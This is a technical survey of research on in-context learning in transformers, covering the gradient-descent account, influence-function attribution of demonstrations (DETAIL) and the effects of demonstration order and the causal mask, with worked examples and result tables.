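Nijkamp, Hayashi and colleagues (2023), however, called the benefit of prefix attention "questionable" in *CodeGen2*, after training models with one billion weights on code and ordinary text. The two kinds of attention made no meaningful difference to how well the models summarised news articles, however many examples the prompt contained. After training on a broad collection of code, the prefix model scored two points lower on a programming test. The researchers suspect this is because a prefix model gets no training signal from the tokens in its prefix, so it learns from fewer tokens per text. The prefix model generally did better on four language-understanding tasks, but those tests used fine-tuning rather than in-context learning.

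These findings may be compatible. The gap in T5 ranged from 0.8 to 9 points depending on the model and benchmark, and summarising an article probably depends little on combining evidence from several examples. Still, the evidence that the causal mask seriously harms in-context learning comes mainly from synthetic regression, and the results for language models are too mixed to extend that conclusion to them.

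### Learning to predict every next token

The regression studies also differ from language modelling in their training objective. Von Oswald and colleagues scored their models only on the final answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. In *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024) studied sequences in which a hidden matrix W determines each vector from the one before, sₜ₊₁ = W·sₜ. W is different in every sequence, so the model must estimate it from the vectors so far to predict the next one. Each step therefore serves as a demonstration for the next.

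For a single causal layer of linear attention, Sander and colleagues proved that the best method is one gradient step on the squared errors of the earlier predictions. The proof assumes that each token already contains its own vector and the previous one, and that the possible matrices W and the model's weights have a simple structure. They call the assumption about tokens strong, since earlier layers would have to build such tokens. When each token contained only its own vector, the best solutions depended on positional encoding to relate tokens to their neighbours.

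Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* that training arrives at the gradient step under a condition on the first vector. The condition holds, for example, when the vector's entries are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. When it fails, training generally leads to something other than plain gradient descent.

Even where training does produce the gradient step, that step may not predict well. Zheng and colleagues proved that the learned method can't recover the rule when the first vector is drawn from a standard normal distribution. An example with single numbers shows why. Let W = −1, so a sequence starting at 1 goes 1, −1, 1, and one starting at 2 goes 2, −2, 2. One gradient step from zero estimates W as η times the average product of neighbouring numbers, which is −1 for the first sequence and −4 for the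 second. Getting W = −1 requires η = 1 for the first and η = ¼ for the second, but the model's weights fix a single η. Dividing by the average square, which a single gradient step doesn't do, would solve the problem.

Text also differs from most regression prompts in that neighbouring items tend to be related. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out what happens in a linear-attention model when the demonstrations' inputs are correlated with one another but not with the query. Under weak correlation, ℓ demonstrations are worth only

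ℓ_eff = ℓ (1 + ρ) / (k₂ + ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the variance of the noise in the labels, and k₂ measures the overall correlation, with a value of 1 when there is none. With ρ = 0.5 and k₂ = 2, for instance, 40 demonstrations are worth 24. This loss comes from redundancy, not order, since the model combines the demonstrations in a single sum.

The error fell when the query was also correlated with the demonstrations. It fell much more with softmax attention than with linear attention, probably because softmax can put most of its weight on the demonstrations most informative about the query. This is a problem for the gradient-descent account because its cleanest results depend on removing the softmax, but language models have softmax attention, and users often choose demonstrations that resemble the query.

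### From regression to trained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some set of weights makes a transformer carry out gradient descent. The second is that language models with weights from ordinary training do this on any well-defined task. The constructions prove the first claim, and the small trained models support it, but those models trained only on the kind of problem they later solved.

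Shen and colleagues also argue that the constructed weights don't resemble real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer values near zero. This objection is weaker than it seems because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction. A model could store x and y in rotated form, which would leave hardly any zeros in its matrices. A better objection is that the construction divides the step size by the number of demonstrations but doesn't explain how a model with fixed weights would adjust when that number changes.

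"Gradient descent" also has two meanings in this debate. In the regression studies, the model being trained is a small function inside the transformer, such as y = w·x. But Dai and colleagues (2023) claimed that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning the transformer itself. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) calls this the strong correspondence and rechecks the evidence for it.

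They took a language model with 1.3 billion weights and compared how its attention outputs changed when demonstrations were added to the prompt with how they changed when the model was fine-tuned on those demonstrations. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the similarity of the two changes was only 0.05 on one set of film reviews and 0.17 on another. A model with random weights, which can't do in-context learning, scored 0.09 and 0.18, so the similarity didn't come from anything the trained model had learned. The results on a second measure, based on attention weights, were less damaging to the claim, because the trained model scored clearly higher than the random one on some datasets, such as 0.31 against 0.05 on five-way film ratings, though not on all.

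Deutch and colleagues also identify a structural mismatch, which they call layer causality. In a forward pass, the computation at layer 5 can depend only on layers 1 to 4. In fine-tuning, the change to layer 5 depends on the gradient of the final error, which passes backwards through every later layer. To reproduce this change, a forward pass would need information from later layers before it reached them.

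To test how much layer causality matters, Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent that respects it. This version converts each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, measures the error of that prediction, and updates only that layer. It raised the average similarity of the attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, and of the changes in attention weights from 0.27 to 0.34. These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues couldn't rule out that side effects, such as this version's larger updates, contributed to the increase. Layer causality is a good argument against the strong correspondence, but it doesn't affect the regression construction, because the gradient for y = w·x needs only the errors already contained in the token representations.

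### The argument from order

Shen and colleagues' main theoretical argument is that in-context learning can't be equivalent to gradient descent because the two respond differently when the examples are reordered. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but in-context learning in a decoder-only model does depend on order. To check this, they gave LLaMA-7B eight news examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more than they did after fine-tuning with gradient descent or with either of two common variants, SGD and Adam.

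Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can be applied to the examples one at a time, which makes order matter. Ding and colleagues' derivation is a more direct reply. With the same weights that give ordinary gradient descent under full attention, their causal model settles at 3 for one order and 1 for the other. Order sensitivity therefore rules out a learner that averages over all the demonstrations, but not an internal learner under a causal mask. The comparison with SGD does not settle the matter either, because SGD usually takes small steps, while the causal construction ends up correcting each new example completely. A stricter test would compare the size and direction of the order effects predicted by the construction with the measured effects, which range from minor to dramatic in current models.

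Shen and colleagues have other evidence against the strong correspondence. They compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning with those after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning on eight examples also gave only 42% accuracy on news topics. It took 512 examples to reach 69%, which they describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples. This gap would be expected if in-context learning relies heavily on recognising familiar tasks, because the model would not have to learn the task from the examples.

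The tests provide less evidence about a small internal learner. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate one by fine-tuning a single weight matrix, in either a middle or a deep layer, and found a similar gap, but they couldn't search all the possible subsets of weights. Fine-tuning a matrix may also be a poor imitation of von Oswald and colleagues' construction, in which the weight that changes isn't stored in the transformer's parameters and appears only in the errors that pass from layer to layer.

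### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, take a different route to the idea that a prompt changes the model. In each layer of a transformer, a small feed-forward network processes every token's vector after attention. Let W be the first matrix of that network, A(C, x) the attention output for token x with context C, and A(x) the output without the context. Dherin and colleagues look for a change ΔW that would make up for removing the context:

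(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

The smallest change that does this is

ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) confirms the formula. The factor A(x)ᵀA(x) cancels against ‖A(x)‖², leaving W A(C, x) − W A(x), which is the missing part. For example, if W = 4, A(x) = 2 and A(C, x) = 3, the output with context is 4 × 3 = 12. The formula gives ΔW = 4 × (3 − 2) × 2 / 2² = 2, and the changed weight produces the same output without context, (4 + 2) × 2 = 12. For vectors, ΔW is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have.

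Unlike the regression construction, this result doesn't require linear attention. Dherin and colleagues extend it to full stacks of layers, and in a ten-layer transformer the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. The result also applies to part of a context, so ΔW can express the effect of removing one demonstration as a change in weights instead of a change in the answer's probability.

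The sequence of weight changes as the context grows can also be written as gradient descent, but this is not very informative, because any sequence of numbers can be written this way by choosing a suitable loss for each step after the fact. For example, if the weight goes from 4 to 6 and then to 5, the first step is gradient descent on the loss −2W and the second is gradient descent on the loss +W, both with a step size of 1. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient-descent form is a consequence of algebra. For them, the content of the result is that each step measures the effect of one more context token on the attention output.

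Three features of the identity make it hard to read as an account of learning. It holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network that can't learn from its prompt, so it can't explain why trained networks can. The change ΔW also depends on x, so each query and each generated token needs its own, whereas ordinary training produces one set of weights for all later queries. Finally, the formula contains A(C, x), so calculating the change that supposedly replaces the context requires first running attention over the whole context. Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit" because the hardware never computes it. For an arbitrary model, then, the identity redescribes the forward pass.

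With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, Dherin and colleagues recover one step of gradient descent on the squared error, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. They also compared the implicit weight changes with real fine-tuning in a transformer trained on regression. The loss fell in a similar way under both, and the changes pointed in similar directions. The similarity in direction is more informative, because quite different methods can lower the loss at similar rates on an easy problem.

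Their most relevant test asks whether a single fixed change could replace the context for every query. They calculated the exact changes for up to 100 queries, then found the one matrix that best approximated all of them. In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, predictions made with this matrix for new queries approached those of the full model as more queries were used to fit it. In that model, the demonstrations seem to act much as training data would, producing a change that can be reused for new queries. A comparable result in a language model, with a single change that worked for new and dissimilar queries, would be much better evidence for the training-data view than the identity is.

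## Can a regression on hidden states show which demonstrations mattered?

If a model's forward pass trained a small regression on the demonstrations, reconstructing that regression would make it possible to use standard statistical tools to find which demonstrations influenced it most. *DETAIL* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to do this for language models. It fits a regression to the model's hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute for each token, and then scores each demonstration with an influence function.

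### Influence functions

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one of its training examples were removed. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z with weights θ. Training finds the weights θ̂ with the lowest average loss over n examples, where all the slopes of the average loss are zero. Giving z a little extra weight ε adds ε∇L(z) to those slopes, so the weights have to move until the slopes are zero again. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly the slopes change:

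change in weights ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z is the same as setting ε = −1/n. Multiplying by the gradient for a test case gives the effect on that case:

rise in test loss when z is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive value means that z helped.

The formula's estimate is good only when each example is a small part of the data. For example, suppose a model has one weight w, the loss is ½(w − y)², and the two examples are y = 1 and y = 3. The best weight is 2, H is 1, and the gradient for the second example is 2 − 3 = −1. The formula predicts that removing this example lowers the weight by ½, to 1.5, but the weight actually falls to 1. With 50 examples of each kind, removing one example with y = 3 lowers the weight by 0.0101, and the formula predicts 0.01.

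The derivation also assumes a smooth loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. Even so, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in a small image network that had not finished training. Calculating H and its inverse exactly takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training examples and p weights, so they used approximations for larger models.

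Self-influence is the same score with the training example as its own test case. It estimates how much worse the model would do on an example without training on that example, so it tends to be high when the other examples don't support the label. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss first.

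None of this carries over directly to in-context learning, because the language model's weights are the same whichever demonstrations the prompt contains. Taken literally, the formula would give every demonstration a score of zero. Zhou (2024) makes the same point in the conference slides for the method, saying that in-context learning has no "gradient".

### From hidden states to scores

DETAIL replaces the language model with a stand-in whose weights do depend on the demonstrations. The justification is the gradient-descent account of in-context learning, which Shen and colleagues and others dispute for ordinary language models. The method has four steps:

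1. Run the whole prompt through the model once. For each demonstration i, take the hidden state mᵢ, a list of d numbers, at the last token before the label. In "A warm, funny film → positive", that token is the arrow. Do the same for the query. The states come from a middle layer, where most of the information about the input should have reached that token.
2. Fit a ridge regression from the states to the labels. For one label, with yᵢ = 1 where demonstration i has that label and 0 where it doesn't, this means choosing the weights β that minimise Σ (mᵢ·β − yᵢ)² + λ‖β‖². Other labels get their own β.
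3. Compute a gradient for each demonstration, and one for the query in the same way: gᵢ = (mᵢ·β − yᵢ) mᵢ + λβ.
4. Combine them into a score. With K = Σ mᵢmᵢᵀ, the influence of demonstration i on the query is n · g_queryᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ gᵢ. For self-influence, gᵢ takes the place of g_query.

The regression needs the penalty λ because a prompt might have 20 demonstrations while d is in the thousands, so without it infinitely many choices of β would fit the labels perfectly. To compute a demonstration's self-influence, the method reuses the state from its original position in the prompt. Moving the demonstration to the end would change its state and require another run.

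Inverting a d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations, which is a few seconds for Llama-2-7B, where d is 4,096. To speed this up, Zhou and colleagues multiply each state by a random matrix that shortens it to d′ numbers. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this projection roughly preserves distances. For 20 demonstrations and d′ = 1,000, squared distances change by at most about 16%. The shorter states made the calculation about ten times faster, and the scores detected wrong labels about as well as before. With so few demonstrations, a standard identity could also replace the large inverse with a 20 × 20 one and give the same result. The published algorithm already uses this identity to find β.

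### What the scores predict

The experiments used the letters A to E as labels, so the models could not rely on the labels' ordinary meanings. The first test used a small transformer trained to match images of the digits 0 and 1 with letters that changed from prompt to prompt. Each image and its letter formed a single token, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. Across 1,013 prompts, accuracy fell faster when Zhou and colleagues removed the demonstrations with the highest influence than when they removed those with the lowest.

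They then tested language models with 20 demonstrations per prompt. They either deleted ten demonstrations or gave them wrong labels, choosing the ten by their influence on the query. Llama-2-13B had these accuracies:

| Task | Delete highest | Delete at random | Delete lowest | Mislabel highest | Mislabel at random | Mislabel lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 57.0% | 57.5% | 70.0% | 38.0% | 50.0% | 63.5% |
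| Film reviews (SST-2) | 65.5% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 22.0% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 63.5% | 69.0% | 79.5% | 20.5% | 31.5% | 42.0% |
| News topics (AG News) | 26.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 17.5% | 38.5% | 56.5% |

The scores clearly separate useful demonstrations from less useful ones, but they have an advantage because the query's gradient includes its correct label. A rule that favoured demonstrations with the same label as the query might produce much the same pattern. On news topics, deleting the ten highest-scoring demonstrations lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy to 14.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. There were about five demonstrations per topic, so those ten could have included every demonstration of the correct topic. Liu's experiments with identical labels suggest that models rarely produce a label missing from the prompt.

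The selection test avoids this problem by scoring demonstrations on 20 validation queries and measuring accuracy on 120 others. Zhou and colleagues gave five of the 20 demonstrations wrong labels, then removed the ten with the lowest total influence. They also used scores from Vicuna-7B, an open model, to choose demonstrations for GPT-3.5, whose hidden states they could not access.

| Task | DETAIL | In-context influence | Integrated gradients | Random | GPT-3.5, DETAIL | GPT-3.5, random |
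|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subj | 74.7% | 58.3% | 65.8% | 65.4% | 84.2% | 66.0% |
| SST-2 | 60.7% | 51.3% | 45.8% | 46.9% | 81.2% | 61.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 55.5% | 52.0% | 44.2% | 45.7% | 69.0% | 42.0% |
| AG News | 41.2% | 39.2% | 35.1% | 37.9% | 51.5% | 44.7% |

DETAIL had the highest accuracy on all four tasks, though on the last two its lead over Nguyen and Wong's in-context influence was about the size of the statistical uncertainty. It took 5 to 10 seconds, compared with 54 to 122 for in-context influence and 458 to 1,208 for integrated gradients. On GPT-3.5, DETAIL beat random selection by an average of 17.9 percentage points.

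When 4 of the 20 demonstrations were mislabelled, checking the demonstrations in order of self-influence found the errors much sooner than checking them in order of leave-one-out score, which did about as well as random checking. The two scores are not quite comparable, because leave-one-out measured the effect on a single query, and a mislabelled demonstration may have little effect on any particular query, whereas self-influence measures how well a demonstration fits with the others.

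Zhou and colleagues also noticed that a mislabelled demonstration did less harm near the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle. They therefore reordered prompts, using self-influence to guess which demonstrations were poor. On SST-2, they ordered demonstrations from highest to lowest self-influence. On the other two tasks, they put the two highest first and the rest from lowest to highest. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.4 points with clean labels and by 2.3 to 3.0 points with three wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, reordering made little difference with clean labels (−0.7 to +0.8 points) but raised accuracy by 2.2 to 3.2 points with three wrong ones.

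Results were mixed on Mamba, a language model that processes text with a running state instead of attention. Deleting high-scoring demonstrations still hurt accuracy more than deleting low-scoring ones. Selecting demonstrations worked on the two-label tasks but did poorly on news topics. On both sets of film reviews, detection of wrong labels was close to guessing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the 2.8-billion-weight model may have been too small to form a good internal learner.

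### A later comparison and the penalty term

Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, compared DETAIL with other methods on tabular foundation models, which predict the label of a new table row from labelled rows given as context. DETAIL did badly. Across 38 datasets, its rank correlation with leave-one-out scores was −0.06 on one model and −0.11 on another. Its AUC for detecting wrong labels (the chance of ranking a wrong label above a correct one) was 0.47 and 0.37, where guessing gives 0.5. Their own method, TICDA, also fits a ridge regression to hidden states, but its correlations were 0.79 and 0.67 and its AUCs were 0.88 and 0.89.

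They trace the main difference in design to the term λβ in DETAIL's gradients. The regression has one penalty for the whole fit, but DETAIL adds the full penalty to the loss of every demonstration, so its formula for removing one demonstration also removes the penalty. The error appears in the original derivation, where summing λI over n demonstrations should give nλI but the final formula contains only λI.

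The effect on the gradients is odd. Let aᵢ = (mᵢ·β − yᵢ) mᵢ be the part of the gradient that comes from demonstration i's own error. At the fitted β, all these parts and λβ add up to zero, so λβ = −Σ aⱼ. Adding this to aᵢ cancels aᵢ itself:

gᵢ = aᵢ + λβ = −(the sum of aⱼ over every demonstration except i)

So the gradient for demonstration i consists entirely of the other demonstrations' gradients, with the sign reversed.

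The extra term can reverse the ranking. Suppose three demonstrations have states of length 1, the dot product of each pair is 0.5, and the labels are 1, 1 and −1, where the last one is wrong. As λ approaches zero, self-influence without the extra term is proportional to 2.25, 2.25 and 6.25, so the wrong label ranks first. With the extra term, the values are proportional to 8.5, 8.5 and 4.5, and the wrong label ranks last. At λ = 1, the values with the extra term are about 0.31, 0.31 and 0.34, so the wrong label ranks first again.

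Zhou and colleagues used self-influence scores to detect wrong labels, with the penalty λ set to 10⁻⁹, and the method worked well. Real hidden states may behave differently from those in the example, and rounding errors could matter with such a small penalty. Either way, it is hard to say what the scores measured.

The results on tables don't show that DETAIL fails on language models. Benihaddadene and colleagues used λ = 10, while the original experiments used 1, 0.01 or 10⁻⁹. Their contexts also had up to 4,096 rows with as few as 512 numbers per hidden state, whereas a language prompt has far fewer demonstrations than numbers per state.

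That difference can also make influence functions inaccurate on short prompts. In a ridge regression with fixed states, removing a demonstration changes β by the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the demonstration's leverage, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the fit at that point depends on its own label. In the earlier example with y = 1 and y = 3, h is ½, so the actual change is twice the estimate. Benihaddadene and colleagues point out that leverage approaches one when a context has fewer demonstrations than dimensions. The estimate can then be far too small, by a factor that varies between demonstrations.

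### Does the model compute this regression?

DETAIL assumes that its regression can stand in for the language model, and good results on selecting demonstrations don't show that the model computes anything like it. A score can identify mislabelled demonstrations because their labels disagree with those of their neighbours, and removing mislabelled demonstrations would help almost any learner.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the same method with vectors from BERT, a separate text encoder, in place of the language model's hidden states. On news topics, selection with BERT's vectors gave 40.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for the original method, so the regression worked almost as well without any information about the model's internal state. On Subj and SST-2, though, BERT's vectors did little better than random selection, so the model's own states did contribute something.

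The scores' successful transfer to GPT-3.5 is similarly ambiguous. It makes them more useful, but scores that work for a different model may reflect the quality of the demonstrations more than how either model used them. Their partial success on Mamba also suggests that they don't depend on attention layers carrying out gradient descent, although Mamba could implement a regression without attention.

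It would be more informative to compare the regression's predictions with the language model's, especially on queries that the model gets wrong. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, did this for a different kind of regression. They proposed that the model predicts a weighted average of the demonstrations' labels:

ŷ = Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

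where K measures how similar demonstration i is to the query x. To test this on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, they used each attention head's weights as the similarities. On film reviews, the average from one head matched up to 89.2% of the model's predictions. On five other tasks, the best head for each matched 63% to 84%. These figures are somewhat flattering because they come from the best of 448 heads, and a single head chosen for its overall performance matched 62% to 82% across all six tasks.

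Label averaging and ridge regression can give different scores for the same states. Suppose demonstrations A and B are identical, C is unrelated to them, and the query is equally similar to all three. Label averaging gives each a third of the weight, so A and B together count twice as much as C. A ridge regression with a small penalty gives A and B together the same weight as C. An experimenter could use prompts with duplicates to test which account better fits a given model.

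Studies of models' internal connections also seem to favour a kind of lookup. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a process in which the model gathers each input's meaning at the token before the label, merges it with the label, and retrieves the merged entries that resemble the query. This supports DETAIL's choice of token but not its choice of regression. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied two-label tasks in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and concludes that each label token becomes a slot that stores the label under the class of the sentence before it. Such a lookup doesn't need to calculate β or invert a matrix.

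### Hidden states are not independent data points

In an ordinary regression, deleting one row of data leaves the other rows as they were. Under a causal mask, each demonstration's state also depends on the demonstrations before it:

mᵢ = m(xᵢ; x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

Deleting a demonstration from the prompt changes every later hidden state, but DETAIL holds those states fixed. It estimates the effect of removing a demonstration from the regression while its influence on the later states remains. This estimate probably leaves out the most for early demonstrations, which can affect the answer through many later ones.

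Benihaddadene and colleagues measured the size of these changes in a tabular model by deleting one row and recomputing the states. With 512 rows, the remaining states typically changed by 2.9% of their length. The change roughly halved each time the number of rows doubled, falling to 0.48% with 4,096 rows, so holding the states fixed is reasonable for a large table. In a prompt with 20 demonstrations, each one makes up 5% of the context, about 25 times the share of one row in the 512-row table. The percentages may not carry over to language models, but holding the states fixed is likely to be a much worse approximation for short prompts. In Gemma-2 2B, *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that ambiguous demonstrations change the representations of unambiguous ones, a kind of dependence that DETAIL leaves out.

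The mask makes DETAIL sensitive to order, since swapping two demonstrations changes their hidden states and therefore their scores. The regression ignores the order of its rows, so all the information about order has to come from the states. As with token scores, a low score could reflect either a demonstration's content or its position.

Using the hidden state at the arrow creates another complication. The model is about to predict the label there, so the state may already contain its guess based on the earlier demonstrations. The regression could then do well partly by using that guess. A mislabelled demonstration would stand out because its label contradicts the guess, whether or not the model computes a regression. With arbitrary letters as labels, the model has nothing to base a guess on at the first demonstration, so early demonstrations might appear mislabelled even when their labels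 are correct.

The forward pass that produces the hidden states also gives the probability of each demonstration's label given everything before it, so an experimenter could rank the demonstrations by how improbable their labels were. If that ranking found wrong labels as well as self-influence does, the regression would add nothing to error detection. Zhou and colleagues compared self-influence only with leave-one-out scores and random checking on this task.

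## How much does the order of the demonstrations matter, and why?

Reordering the demonstrations can change the model's answer as well as DETAIL's scores. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points just by reordering its examples, according to *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *Rethinking Invariance in In-context Learning* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a year later, Lu and colleagues found that accuracy on film reviews could vary from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. These figures compare good orders with bad ones, so the typical variation was smaller.

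### Order compared with choice

Li and colleagues asked whether the order of demonstrations matters as much as the choice of demonstrations. For each model and dataset, they took ten sets of 8 to 28 demonstrations and sorted each set into a default order, by label and then alphabetically. They then applied the same ten random permutations to every set and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation of accuracy across the permutations of a single set, averaged over all sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across sets under a single permutation, averaged over all permutations.

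| Model | Order, in points | Selection, in points | Selection ÷ order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek Distill 7B | 2.87 | 2.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |
| All models and datasets | 1.97 | 2.25 | 1.14 |

On average, changing the demonstrations mattered only 14% more than reordering them. For GPT-5 Nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, order mattered more. Most of this effect came from two classification datasets, where the model's order sensitivity was 3.8 and 6.1 points, compared with about one point on exam questions and school mathematics.

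The comparison probably understates the role of order. Changing the set while keeping the permutation also puts new content in each position, so the effect of order adds to the variation down the columns of the table as well as along the rows. If no permutation is good for every set, the variance down a column is the variance between the sets' average accuracies plus the variance along a row. The averages above then imply that the sets' average accuracies have a standard deviation of √(2.25² − 1.97²) ≈ 1.1 points, about half the standard deviation across orders of a single set.

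The order of the demonstrations can still have a large effect. When Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B encyclopedia entries to sort into 14 categories, its accuracy averaged 32.6% over 128 orders. The order that did best on separate development questions reached 63.7% on the test. But good orders did not transfer between datasets. The best order for one set of mathematics problems gave 14.5% accuracy on another, compared with 14.8% for a random order. The study did not include the largest commercial models, for which the effects could be smaller.

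Zhang and colleagues found a standard deviation across orders of about 11% of the mean loss, which they considered minor. Their prompts had only four demonstrations and their tasks had two possible answers, whereas Li and colleagues used longer prompts and up to 14 labels. Zhang and colleagues also measured loss instead of accuracy.

The two results may be closer than they look. For a model with 80% accuracy, a standard deviation of two points is a tenth of the 20% error rate. Whether that is minor depends on the size of the effect being studied. On film reviews, Zhang and colleagues got a loss of 0.16 with demonstrations chosen by their kernel surrogate and 0.20 with those chosen by the linear surrogate. A variation of 11% would be about half of that gap.

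*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) supports the expectation that order matters more in prompts with written reasoning. It tested five random orders of each set of demonstrations and found that the spread in accuracy stayed low on tasks without reasoning but grew with the number of demonstrations on reasoning tasks.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers, so the change on single prompts is the relevant figure for explaining one answer. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, reordering twelve demonstrations left the mean margin between the two labels unchanged, but the margin moved by more than one nat on half of the prompts. A change of one nat multiplies the odds between the labels by about 2.7. The attention heads that read the demonstrations favoured later ones, and another 24 heads offset this on average. With those 24 switched off, the model favoured whichever label came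 last.

### Evidence on the causal mask

The causal mask is a plausible cause of order sensitivity, because it makes the amount of context each demonstration receives depend on its position. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, compared causal models with prefix models. They tested each query with ten demonstrations in 20 random orders. Among the queries that a majority vote over the 20 answers got right, they measured the share that the model got wrong in at least one order. On five-way film ratings, that share was 45% to 58% for the four causal models and 7% to 19% for the three prefix models. On exam questions, it was 18% to 25% for the causal models and 10% to 11% for the prefix models.

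They also moved one demonstration step by step from the front of the prompt to the back and compared the vectors of one of its tokens across positions. The similarity was typically above 0.90 in a prefix model, Flan-T5-XL, but fell as low as 0.55 in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

These models differ in much more than the mask, including their training data and positional encodings. Stability can also be a sign of weakness, since a model that gave everything the same rating would be perfectly stable. Flan-T5-XXL was the most stable model on the film ratings, but its majority vote was right on only 36.4% of them, the lowest of the seven models.

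A model that could first rearrange its demonstrations internally into a standard order, such as alphabetical, would give the same answer for every order of the prompt. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on this kind of rearrangement that comes from the causal mask alone. In the paper's task, the model receives a scrambled sequence with a description of the scrambling and has to reproduce the original sequence in its internal vectors.

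One paper showed that, for every reordering of the demonstrations, a causal transformer of any depth fails to restore the original order on at least some sequences. If "Japan → Tokyo" comes before "France → Paris", restoring alphabetical order means putting information about France in the first slot, but the vectors in that slot cannot depend on anything later. Without the causal mask, two layers are enough, and the accuracy of small trained models rose from chance to nearly perfect.

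A causal model could avoid depending on order without sorting the demonstrations, so the theorem doesn't show that its answers must depend on order. For example, a single layer of linear attention that ignores position and sums over the demonstrations gives the query the same result in any order. Alur and colleagues also found that blank "scratch" tokens after the input make the task possible with the mask in place, since those tokens can attend to everything before them. In a real prompt, the query and the generated tokens might serve the same purpose. The proof also covers a simplified transformer without feed-forward layers.

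### Mask and position together

Reordering changes each demonstration's positional encoding as well as its context. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) traces order effects to this encoding, using experiments that change token positions and train small models from scratch. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) found that, in regression tasks, giving every demonstration the same positional encoding made transformers more accurate on data unlike their training data. But *RoToR* (2025) notes that changing positions alone can't guarantee the same answer for every order, because the causal mask remains.

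Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, varied position and the mask separately. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, 75 multiple-choice questions with the four options in all 24 orders. In some runs, each option kept the position it would have in one fixed order, wherever it appeared in the text. In others, the mask followed that order.

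| Positions | Mask | Same answer in all 24 orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| follow the text | follows the text | 49.3% | 38.9% |
| fixed | follows the text | 20.0% | 28.7% |
| follow the text | fixed | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| fixed | fixed | 96.0% | 32.4% |

Fixing both the positions and the attention mask removed nearly all the sensitivity to order, while fixing only one increased it, probably because training never included a mismatch between the two. For example, with fixed positions and an ordinary mask, a token may be unable to attend to another token whose position number is lower than its own.

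Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, trained models under each arrangement, which should reduce this problem. The task was to choose among candidate actions listed in a prompt. Amit's block-causal mask lets each candidate attend to the shared introduction and to its own earlier tokens, but not to other candidates. Every candidate's positions also restart at the same number. With Gemma 3 1B, reordering the candidates changed this share of the choices:

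| | Ordinary positions | Positions restart |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal mask | 8.30% | 12.16% |
| Candidates isolated | 3.82% | 0.11% |

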